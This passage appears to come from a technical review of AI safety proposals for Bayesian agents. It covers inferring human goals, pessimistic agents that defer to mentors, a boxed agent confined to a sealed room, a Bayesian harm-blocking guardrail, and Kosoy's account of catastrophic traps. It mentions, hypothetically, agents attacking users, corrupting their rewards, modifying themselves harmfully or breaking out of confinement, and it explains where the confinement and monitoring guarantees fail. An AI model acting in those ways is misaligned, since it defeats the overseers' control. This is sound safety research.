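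This result holds even if the machine knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so exact Bayesian inference would not help. The machine needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, such as a view of which choices are mistakes. One popular assumption, that people plan optimally, is implausible because optimal planning is intractable. A machine that assumed this of chess players would conclude that anyone who lost from a winning position wanted to lose.

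One response is to model specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's goals. Another is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited mental resources. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that the second approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they say is false.

A third response is to learn how people plan by giving them known goals. Laidlaw and colleagues showed players a blueprint of a house and recorded how they built it. In ten minutes, real players finished 80 per cent of the house, models of near-optimal builders finished almost all of it, and a model that combined imitation with search finished 75 per cent. The near-optimal models predicted the players' actions badly, and the combined model predicted them much better. But researchers can't assign people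 their goals in life, so applying such a model more widely assumes that people pursue their own goals in much the same way as assigned ones.

### Cautious Bayesian agents

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent in 2020. It collects the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability passes a threshold, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those hypotheses. It can also defer to a mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a kind of event that has not happened before, and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

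The list of hypotheses the agent considers depends on exact probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the agent's evidence gives a probability of 0.94 that the new lever is good. The agent must also consider that the lever is bad, so it pulls the safe lever. If approximate inference gives 0.96 instead, the agent considers only the good case, pulls the new lever and has a 6 per cent chance of breaking the machine. A higher threshold can allow for such errors, but choosing one requires knowing how large they can be.

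*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) relies on confinement. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it is designed to maximise.

The agent could still be dangerous if it believed that outside events affected its current reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to world-models that need more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model containing this error needs more memory than the true model. With a strong enough penalty, the agent's most probable model almost certainly becomes harmless and stays so.

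This guarantee holds only in the limit, and only if the agent finds the exact most probable model. An approximate search might return a slightly less probable model that is not harmless. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable" and make only informal claims about its earlier behaviour. They expect the agent to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A practical system could also use the room and the short episodes, but the proof would not apply to it.

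Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a separate Bayesian system should estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high. The system looks for a plausible theory of the world that predicts harm, instead of relying on its single best theory. One version of the argument uses a general fact about Bayesian learning. If the true theory has prior probability $w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta w$. With $w=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, a system that checks every theory with a posterior of at least 1/2,000 has at least a 95% chance of always including the true one. It never has to check more than 2,000 theories at a time, because the posteriors sum to 1.

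An approximate posterior might give the true theory so little weight that the check leaves it out. If the approximation is always within a factor of ten of the exact posterior, the system can lower its cut-off tenfold and keep the guarantee, although it will block more harmless actions. But estimating probabilities to within a fixed factor is NP-hard in general, so the system could rely on such a bound only in problems with special structure. If there are too many theories to list, the system must also search for the plausible one that predicts the most harm.

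### Catastrophes as traps

Kosoy argues that traps are central to AI risk, because attacks on the user, corruption of the machine's inputs or rewards, and harmful self-modification can all be modelled as traps. The environments that matter most for safety are therefore those, like the switch problem, where Bayes-optimal behaviour is hardest to approximate.

A small error in average reward can also hide a large danger. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy all future reward. A patient agent guaranteed to come within 1 per cent of the best value may still have a chance of catastrophe about one percentage point higher than the optimal agent's, and it cannot learn from the catastrophe afterwards.

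The switch problem is dangerous because the agent has no safe alternative to finding the right settings, and the machine breaks if it fails. If the agent could walk away at the start and receive 0.5 a day, it could avoid the trap without planning, although it might never learn whether it could have earned 1 a day. When a safe default exists, intractability makes an agent less useful but need not make it less safe. An off switch or a mentor can provide such a default, and Kosoy's expanding safety envelope starts from actions already known to be safe.

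Kosoy suggests that an agent be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss, and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. This rule falls short of Bayes-optimality but may be good enough. At the lever machine, the agent would inspect if it could and otherwise keep to the safe lever. The rule gives little guidance when every available action, including doing nothing, might cause irreversible harm. For example, a system that controls a power grid may not be able to stop safely.
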